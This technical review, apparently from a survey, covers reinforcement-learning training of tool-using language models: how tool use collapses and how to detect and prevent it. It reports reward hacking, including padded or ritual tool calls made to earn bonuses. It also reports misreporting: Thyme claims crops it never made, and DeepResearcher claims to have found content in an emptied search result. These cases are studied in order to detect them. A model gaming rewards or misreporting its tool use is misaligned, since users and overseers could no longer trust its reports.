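PyVision-Video scored 44.0% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos. It used about 5,000 visual tokens per question, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed about 45,000 for its best score of 38.0%. Most of its tool calls are necessary, since 87.4% of them fetch frames that the model couldn't otherwise see.

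### Calls that only show the image again

The image model's calls are harder to judge. The model took more than three turns on most test questions, and a large share of its calls only displayed the original image again, unchanged. Zhao and colleagues interpret these calls as a way to revisit the image. Revisiting it may help, as it did in Tian and colleagues' experiments, but these calls are also an easy way to earn another 0.1 in reward. Testing the model with only these calls blocked would help to decide between the two explanations.

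Zhao and colleagues think the number of tool calls rises because correct rollouts with fewer calls get negative advantages. Their evidence is that such rollouts become rarer as calls become more frequent. This would also happen if something else caused the rise, because once nearly every rollout makes many calls, there are few rollouts with few calls left to penalise.

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, tested whether a model needs the images its tools return. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 example rollouts, either with the returned images or with a short text placeholder instead, and tested each version in the same way. The model averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks without the images and 69.8% with them. They conclude that the useful part of a call is its text, which names a region and what to look for there.

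Their results don't establish that the text helps either. The original model averaged 73.9% on the same benchmarks when answering directly, so neither version gained overall from using tools. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on rollouts with empty reasoning and code that did nothing averaged 71.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on full reasoning and code. The experiments do show that a model can routinely make calls on these benchmarks without needing the images they return.

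A reward could instead depend on whether each call was useful. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether the image from each call contains what the question asks about. It then scales the tool reward by the share of calls that ran and produced a helpful image. If an image isn't helpful, the model being trained gets only the verdict and the reason. Displaying the same image four times therefore no longer earns more just because it adds calls.

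Wang and colleagues tested whether such verdicts help by adding them to the tool results of two existing models without retraining. Accuracy rose in ten of twelve comparisons. However, the verdicts came from a 235-billion-parameter model, and its written reasons may also have helped the smaller models with the question. In FaithEyes itself, the trained model judges its own calls, which avoids that problem, but the model could learn to inflate the resulting reward.

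*S1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for scientific images, describes a simpler safeguard against padding. The tool reward is highest for one call and lower for none, and it declines gradually with each additional call. This discourages repeated calls, but it also lowers the reward for a third or fourth call even when the model needs it.

### Starting with many calls

ASTER has no bonus for calls. It uses a plain outcome reward and relies on the cold start to keep the exchange going. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to solve mathematics problems with Python and kept about 45,000 rollouts in which every call ran and the final answer was correct. They then compared five ways to start GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model:

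| Start | What happened to tool use during GRPO |
|---|---|
| No cold start | It stayed close to the minimum |
| No cold start, reward only for correct answers with a tool call | It rose at first, then often shrank to shallow checks |
| ReTool examples, which replace calculations in text solutions with code | It rose at first, then fell to a low level |
| DemyAgent examples, from a model specialised in code | It settled at about four calls per question |
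| ASTER's 45,000 examples | It remained high |

The ReTool and DemyAgent examples mostly contained one or two calls. Of the three example sets, only ASTER's led to higher final accuracy than training without a cold start. The sets also came from different sources, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of calls.

A second experiment used only ASTER's own examples, grouped by number of tool calls. The 4,000 rollouts with at least nine calls gave the highest accuracy on AIME 2025 after GRPO. The full set came second, followed by 37,000 rollouts with at most five calls and then 22,000 with at most one. The best set was also the smallest, so its advantage can't come from having more examples.

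A smaller set could also help by changing the model less. If each cold start used the standard six passes through its examples, the 4,000 rollouts required about 190 updates and the 22,000 about 1,030. The number of updates can't explain the whole ranking, because the full set required even more and still beat the set with at most one call. Problems that take nine calls may also be harder or teach longer reasoning. A cold start on 4,000 randomly chosen examples would be a useful control.

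Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to exploration. In the comparison of five starts, ASTER's entropy stayed highest throughout training, while entropy with ReTool or without a cold start was lower and fell faster. The subset with at least nine calls also kept entropy higher than the other subsets did. These results fit their explanation, but the number of calls and entropy changed together. In Kim and colleagues' Mini-o3 experiments, encouraging entropy improved accuracy even though the model almost stopped zooming, so some of ASTER's benefit might come from higher entropy rather than from the calls.

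A dense start could also give the model more time to improve its tool use before training removes it, because under the share equation the tool-use rate changes slowly when nearly every rollout uses the tool.

### Worse before it gets better

The cold start with many tool calls at first made the models much worse at mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. In the last row, the finished 4-billion-parameter model has a budget of 90,000 tokens per problem, compared with 30,000 in the row above.

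| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, original | 47.5 | 38.3 | 25.8 |
| 1.7 billion, after cold start | 19.4 | 19.0 | 11.3 |
| 1.7 billion, after GRPO | 64.6 | 59.6 | 47.5 |
| 4 billion, original | 76.7 | 72.7 | 48.1 |
| 4 billion, after cold start | 62.5 | 54.6 | 43.3 |
| 4 billion, after GRPO | 82.3 | 85.0 | 73.3 |
| 4 billion, after GRPO, larger budget | 85.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |

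A developer who chose the cold start with the best immediate score would have rejected this one. The original models couldn't use Python, so the final gains come from both better reasoning and access to a tool.

Tool calls didn't rise steadily in ASTER either. In the first stage of GRPO, the average number of calls fell and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues then raised the context limit from 18,000 to 32,000 tokens and removed problems that the model always solved. After that, calls, response length and accuracy all rose. A drop in calls can therefore be a temporary stage in which the model stops making redundant ones.

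The strongest evidence that ASTER's tool calls matter comes from experiments that limited their number. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with up to 50 calls per problem and another with up to 10, then tested both with different limits.

| Calls allowed in training | Accuracy with 2 calls allowed | Accuracy with 256 calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.5% | 77.7% |
| 50 | 32.3% | 83.0% |

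The model trained with more calls gained far more from them but also became more dependent on them. When limited to two calls, it did much worse than the original model had done on either AIME without tools. Some of that loss may come from interrupting a plan that needed more calls, in which case the test exaggerates how much each call contributes.

### What happened in DeepEyesV2

Zhao and colleagues cite DeepEyesV2, an earlier system with Python and web search, as an example of falling tool use. But *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two different declines.

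When Qwen2.5-VL was trained without a cold start, it at first wrote some Python, much of it faulty, then stopped writing code and produced short reasoning followed by direct answers. With the tool bonus from DeepEyes, it began to write code that ran. Later, however, it wrote exactly one block of code per question, which looked like tool use but usually contained only placeholder comments.

For the final system, Hong and colleagues used a cold start and then trained with DAPO, rewarding only accuracy and format. Tool use fell again during reinforcement learning, from most questions to far fewer. But the number of calls still varied widely between rollouts, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.8% on V\* and from 56.8% to 63.7% on MMSearch. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to skip unnecessary calls.

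The variation rules out a habit of making exactly one call, but it doesn't prove that the model calls tools on the right questions. Still, making fewer calls didn't obviously hurt the model's scores. PyVision-Image, which makes many calls, scored less than a point higher on both HR-Bench tests, but 6.9 points higher on V\*.

Shao and colleagues later trained on the public part of DeepEyesV2's cold-start data, which lacks the long text-only reasoning examples. With GRPO, the model stopped making tool calls by step 300 and was still making none at step 800, while scoring 75–80% on V\*. So a cold start full of tool use does not guarantee that a model will keep calling tools. Direct answers were already competitive on these questions, whereas ASTER's model benefits from continuing to use Python for exact computation.

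The version that received placeholders instead of images also stopped making tool calls at step 200, but it recovered and used tools on 75% of test questions at step 800. The usefulness of the returned images can't easily explain this recovery. Each version was run only once, so luck could be part of the reason.

These results favour teaching the exchange with examples, then letting outcome rewards determine how much of it the model keeps. A permanent bonus changes the training objective, so it can reward useless calls even when the model knows how to make good ones. A cold start doesn't change the reward, but it also can't keep the model using a tool that helps only on rare questions if direct answers score better on all the others. PyVision-RL combines a cold start with a bonus, and a natural next test would be to remove the bonus partway through training.

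### Reports on larger models

Large models can have this problem too. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of vision-language models with rewards for correct answers and for good reasoning over several turns. In early experiments, the models learned to make a single tool call regardless of the task, which was enough to earn both rewards. The developers added a reward that compares the number of calls with a target that another model estimates in advance from the task's difficulty. This avoids rewarding the model for making ever more calls, but a poor estimate would train it to make too many or too few.

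*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on Moonshot AI's model of that name, describes a related problem in a system of parallel agents. An orchestrator model can divide a task among subagents, whose parameters stay fixed during training. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator stops delegating and a single agent does everything. Kimi's announcement of the model calls this a common failure mode. The training method isn't standard GRPO, but like GRPO it subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward.

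The remedy is a temporary bonus:

$$R=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of their subtasks that they complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards the final result. The second term is meant to counter "spurious parallelism", which the first encourages and in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. This protection is incomplete because trivial subtasks would also have a high completion rate. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, so eventually only $r_{\text{perf}}$ remains. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot hasn't published the exact schedules.

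The developers also limit what they call critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ the number that subagent $i$ takes. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents then take 10, 8 and 6 steps in parallel, the total is 11 instead of 25. Delegation therefore lets the system do more work within the limit, without any payment per agent. A useless fourth subagent that takes 10 steps would bring no benefit, but it would also cost nothing by this measure.

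Both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the finished system scored 79.0% with parallel agents and 72.7% with one, and the parallel agents were up to 4.5 times as fast. These results are a good reason to preserve delegation. But the report doesn't include a run without the temporary bonus, so it doesn't show how far delegation would have fallen or how much accuracy would have dropped as a result.

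## How to detect the collapse in training rollouts

Average reward can rise while a model loses a skill it needs, so developers also have to check what the rollouts contain. (In this section, a direct answer is a rollout with no tool call, however long its reasoning.) A monitoring procedure could go as follows:

1. Before training, have the starting model attempt every question several times without tools. Sort the questions into difficulty classes by how often it succeeds, and keep the classes fixed.
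2. At every training step, record the response length, tool-use rate, calls per question and share of calls that run, separately for each class.
3. Record the success rate and mean advantage of tool-using rollouts and direct answers separately.
4. Record the share of groups with identical rewards and the distance from the reference model.
5. Read a random sample of rollouts from each class, including correct ones.
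6. Every 50 steps or so, test the model on held-out questions with the tool on, with the tool off, and with false tool results.

Eight attempts per question give only rough difficulty classes. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, it will still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

Length needs its own plot because it can fall before accuracy does, as it did in the run on one geometry problem. Distance from the reference model can also be a warning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares three single-problem runs. In the run on the hard problem, the model reached a high reward only after moving much further from the reference model than it did in the other two.

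The third step often gives the earliest sign that a model will abandon a tool, because the difference in success rates drives the tool-use rate. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to examine images with Python. Without a cold start, the model's rollouts with code were correct less often than its direct answers, and it soon stopped writing code. In runs with many turns, developers should also add up the advantages of all tool tokens, since long failed rollouts can make the total negative even when most rollouts succeed.

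### An invented batch

Suppose a trainer samples eight rollouts for each of 100 questions. Without a tool, the starting model can usually answer 75 of them (the easy ones) but can rarely answer the other 25 (the hard ones). The table compares rollouts for these questions at steps 20 and 120. All the numbers are invented. Advantages are rewards minus the class average, before any division by the standard deviation.

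| | Easy, step 20 | Easy, step 120 | Hard, step 20 | Hard, step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use rate | 50% | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Success with the tool | 65% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Success of direct answers | 85% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Success overall | 75% | 89% | 28% | 13% |
| Mean advantage, tool | −0.10 | −0.19 | +0.12 | +0.27 |
| Mean advantage, direct | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.03 |

Accuracy on the hard questions more than halves, but the drop isn't visible in the reward curve because accuracy across all 800 rollouts rises from 63% to 70%. If the model had kept its old tool-use rate on the hard questions, overall accuracy would have reached 74%.

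Splitting the rollouts by difficulty shows that the tool helps on hard questions, where its mean advantage is positive at both steps. Without the split, the tool would look harmful, because 58% of all tool-using rollouts succeed at step 20, compared with 69% of direct answers. The model uses the tool less on hard questions anyway, which suggests that the habit of answering directly has spread from the easy ones. If so, adding hard questions to the training mix would be a better remedy than a bonus for every call.

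### What the patterns mean

| Outcome | Tool-use rate | Calls per tool-using rollout | Calls that run | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Falls towards zero | Steady or falling | Often steady | Direct answers have the higher mean advantage |
| Ritual calls | Stays high | Settles at a fixed number, often one | Nearly all | The same command for every question |
| Malformed calls | Depends on how the program counts calls | Depends on how the program counts calls | Falls | Call markers in the wrong place |
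| Repeated calls | Stays high | Often rises | Can stay high | Identical arguments, and more rollouts that reach the turn limit |

These patterns can overlap. A model whose calls keep failing may repeat them for a while and then stop using the tool. Abandoning the tool can also be harmless, as long as accuracy on the hard questions does not fall.

The number of calls per question can reveal a problem that the tool-use rate misses. In the knowledge-graph experiments, the model dropped from 3.0 calls per question to 1.0 as the quote-and-stop habit became dominant, but it still used the tool. Sun and Kazakov also sorted every test rollout into one of seven categories. These separate correct answers that came through the tool from those that came from memory or involved no call, and they sort wrong answers by problems such as misuse of the tool or facts missing from the graph. Developers could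 track how many rollouts fall into each category during training.

### Switching the tool off

You can't tell from logs whether a model needs its tool calls, because an unnecessary call also runs without errors and often comes before a correct answer. The simplest test is to remove the tool and see whether accuracy drops.

When Sun and Kazakov did this, the model that made one ritual call per question solved about as many questions in 16 attempts as before (a difference of −0.4 percentage points). The tool added 14.2 points at step 100 for the model trained to vary its commands, and 11.4 points at step 400 for the version with a stronger KL penalty.

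A tester can switch a tool off by removing its description from the prompt, or by leaving the description there and blocking the calls. Removing the description is the fairer test of whether the tool helps, because blocking can itself lower accuracy, as it did in the zoom experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B.

A gap of zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. If the tool corrects 30 answers and makes 30 others wrong, average accuracy doesn't change, so the tester should compare answers question by question and count both kinds of change. Even when no answers change, the tool may be useless, or it may be useful but ignored by the model. To tell which, the tester has to look at what the tool returned and what the model did with it.

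### Checking and corrupting what the tool returns

Hou and colleagues first checked whether models zoom in on relevant parts of the image. They showed GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. A rollout passed if at least one of its crops did. On V\*, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct rollouts and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed.

They then corrupted the crops during the test by masking them, replacing them with noise or with random crops from elsewhere, or removing them. The table gives results on V\* as percentages of all questions. The last two columns show how often the random crop changed the reasoning and the answer.

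| Model | Accuracy | Correct with a relevant crop | Reasoning changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 28.3 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | not reported | not reported |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 82.7 | 8.9 |

DeepEyes and CodeV are equally accurate, but CodeV finds relevant regions more often, and its output changes far more in response to what its tool returns. Thyme, another model that edits images with code, called its visual tools in fewer than 10% of rollouts and sometimes wrote as if it had cropped an image when it hadn't.

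A crop of nearly the whole picture could pass the relevance check. The check also counts a correct answer without any crop as a failure, so a low score can mean either that the model cropped the wrong area or that it didn't crop. CodeV also has an advantage on this check because its training rewarded tool results that another model judged to be useful evidence. The corruption test is better evidence for CodeV because its training didn't include corrupted results.

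Even so, none of the four corruptions changed more than 10% of CodeV's answers. Hou and colleagues found that the model often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly, which can be sensible if the full image already shows enough. A stricter test would use only questions that the model fails with the tool off and solves with it on. It would also include repeat runs with the real crops, because sampling randomness alone can change some answers.

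Rewarding useful tool results also improved accuracy. CodeV averaged 69.7% on perception benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that had the same cold start but was rewarded only for correct answers. That version drifted towards reasoning in text alone.

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in search agents. They define tool-call hacking as earning a high reward for correct answers and well-formed calls with reasoning that doesn't depend on what the tools return. In one test, they replaced the contents of a search result with the single word "content". An agent called DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. Their own agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They describe the difference as consistent but give only one example and no rates, so the test doesn't show how common the failure is.

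They also built a test of this kind into training. After each search, their agent has to write whether the results were helpful and cite the useful ones. The trainer then changes some of the results and computes

$$R_{\text{swap}}=s\,(q'-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability of a "yes" verdict with the real results and $q'$ the probability with the changed ones. If the agent wrote "yes", the trainer replaces the cited text with something unrelated and $s$ is −1. If it wrote "no", the trainer inserts a passage that looks relevant and $s$ is +1. An agent whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when its evidence disappears therefore earns 0.6.

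With this and several other rewards, the agent answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, as judged by a language model, compared with 61.7% for a version of DeepResearcher with the same tools. But this reward depends only on the verdict, so an agent could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory. The final answer therefore needs its own corruption test.

Ma and colleagues also track how evenly an agent spreads its calls over $K$ tools:

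$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln K}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. The measure is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. The retrained DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the web browser. If a third tool received the rest, the measure would be about 0.22. A low value isn't always a fault, since one tool may suit most questions.

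Adding an irrelevant tool tests more directly whether an agent chooses tools well. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, the extra tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered the score of Ma and colleagues' agent only from 45.6 to 43.9.

### Reward variance and entropy as warnings

The tests above take extra computation, so an early warning that needs little computation would be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *RAGEN*, while training small Qwen2.5 models on games and a simulated online shop. In several runs they saw what they call the Echo Trap, in which varied reasoning gave way to a few fixed phrases and performance then collapsed.

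The spread of rewards within groups often fell before the average reward did. In a PPO run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, the standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Bandit, a choice between two gambles, the standard deviation reached its low point around step 70, while the reward peaked at step 120. But in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. Sudden jumps in the size of the updates came later and usually meant the model wouldn't recover.

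Reward variance can also fall because the model is succeeding. With a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate of $s$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which is 0.3 whether the model is right 10% or 90% of the time. Developers therefore need to read the standard deviation together with the average reward.

Written reasoning also shrank over 200 steps, from 66 tokens to 18 on Bandit and from 307 to 90 on Sokoban. On Bandit, a model trained without reasoning scored 81%, compared with 100% for one trained with it. On Sokoban, the scores were 20.7% and 21.5%, so most of the lost reasoning there may have contributed little.

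Entropy is harder to interpret. In the *RAGEN* experiments, it fell steadily when training went well, and rapid rises or erratic changes often came with collapse. But steady entropy isn't proof of good reasoning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe template collapse, in which a model words its reasoning in many ways but writes much the same thing whatever the question. They split the total variety of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

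$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures the variety among responses to the same input $X$, which is what entropy metrics usually track. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ falls while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

To estimate this dependence, the trainer takes a piece of reasoning and calculates how likely the model would be to write it in response to each input in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its input, the model should usually be most likely to write it in response to the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, purely templated reasoning would be matched to the correct input only 1.6% of the time, the rate expected by chance. In the reported runs, the share of correct matches fell well before task performance did. Format checks could not replace this test, because some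 runs had near-perfect formatting but reasoning that barely depended on the input.

Across runs with different training settings, one version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore the better guide, but its correlation with success is only moderate. In a counterexample from the same study, training on only the best and worst rollouts for each question raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

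They also trained four models on questions with different amounts of reward variance. The model trained on the quarter with the highest variance solved 21.1% of Sokoban puzzles, and the one trained on the quarter with the lowest solved 11.0%. Their entropies were similar, at 2.02 and 1.87. When rewards hardly vary, the KL and entropy terms dominate the update, and those terms don't depend on whether the reasoning fits the question.

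Entropy can also miss the loss of a tool entirely. In the Mini-o3 experiments, the run that kept entropy high still stopped zooming.

### An alarm for strategy collapse

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* looks for a warning of collapse in how similarly a model's responses affect training. The researchers trained models with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO (which clips whole responses instead of tokens), and GRPO with either a KL penalty or a similar Jensen–Shannon penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2026 eventually dropped abruptly with all five.

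One way to define a strategy is by how responses affect each other in training. Two responses belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one also makes the other more likely, and if updates from other responses affect both similarly. On mathematics problems, these strategies roughly matched the solution methods that a language model identified.

Their main theorem says that, after an initial period, one strategy takes nearly all the probability on a question:

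$$\Pr\Big(\max_\alpha \nu_\alpha\ge 1-\zeta\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\nu_\alpha$ is the probability that the model uses strategy $\alpha$, and $\zeta$ and $\delta$ can be small. The theorem covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and assumes that:

- the training and test questions come from the same distribution, and there are many of both;
- the trainer uses gradient descent and samples from the updated model at every step;
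- test accuracy stays above 0% and below 100%;
- the learning rate $\eta$, clipping limit $\varepsilon$ and response length $T$ satisfy $\eta\ll\varepsilon<1\ll T\ll 1/\eta\ll T^3$.

A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and responses of 1,000 tokens meet the conditions on $\eta$ and $T$. But people usually train large models with Adam, which rescales the gradients, so the theorem doesn't describe a typical run exactly.

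Settling on one strategy isn't necessarily bad, since it could be the best one. The argument for collapse therefore depends on a second theorem, that a model must keep a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. This theorem rests on the assumption that different questions rarely share an answer. The assumption fails on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, and the researchers accept that a model can come to rely on fewer strategies there without its accuracy collapsing.

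Tracking strategies directly would be too expensive, so they propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For a group of $G$ responses,

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\lVert v_1+\dots+v_G\rVert^2}{\lVert v_1\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert v_G\rVert^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. If the responses pull the scores in unrelated directions, MEI is 1. If they all pull in the same direction with equal strength, it is $G$. The researchers measured MEI on two models before reinforcement learning and set the alarm three standard deviations above normal, at 1.013. In the GRPO run they show, MEI crossed this line early in training, then surged shortly before accuracy collapsed.

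The threshold is very easy to cross. In a group of 16 with gradients of equal size, an MEI of 1.013 requires an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009. If two of the 16 responses are identical and the rest are unrelated, MEI is 1.125. A model that correctly learns to give short answers to easy questions will produce many identical responses, so it could cross the threshold without losing anything useful.

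Noise could also push MEI across a three-standard-deviation line. If MEI varied normally and independently at each step, a 500-step run would have about a 49% chance of crossing the line at least once, even if nothing changed. A developer could wait for several crossings in a row, but would still need to know how often healthy runs cross the line and then keep improving. An early crossing is therefore a reason to run the other tests, but not to stop training.

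The study's remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model suggests four solution methods for each question, and the trainer samples a separate group of responses for each method. A penalty then keeps the methods growing at similar rates:

$$J_S=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal U\,\|\,\operatorname{softmax}(z-z^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $z$ holds the average log-probability of each method's correct responses, $z^{\text{ref}}$ the same values before reinforcement learning, and $\mathcal U$ gives every method an equal share. If all four methods become more likely by the same factor, the penalty doesn't change. It only acts when one pulls ahead of the others.

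The table compares Mesh Learning with the best of the five standard recipes on each test. The figures are accuracy in per cent, averaged over four attempts per question.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, best standard recipe | Qwen2.5-7B, Mesh Learning | Qwen3-4B, best standard recipe | Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
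| MATH-500 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 34.3 | 36.7 | 45.8 | 47.9 |

Mesh Learning also did best on programming problems and with a model from the Phi family. The suggested methods alone didn't explain the gains, since GRPO with the same suggestions still scored 43.3% on AIME 2026 with Qwen3-4B. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's 13.4-point lead is 16 more correct attempts out of 120, and the larger model's lead is four more.

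None of these experiments involved a choice between using a tool and answering directly. Mesh Learning could treat those as two methods, which might keep the model from abandoning a useful tool. But the penalty compares how fast methods grow, not how accurate they are, so it could also preserve a tool that the model would do better without.
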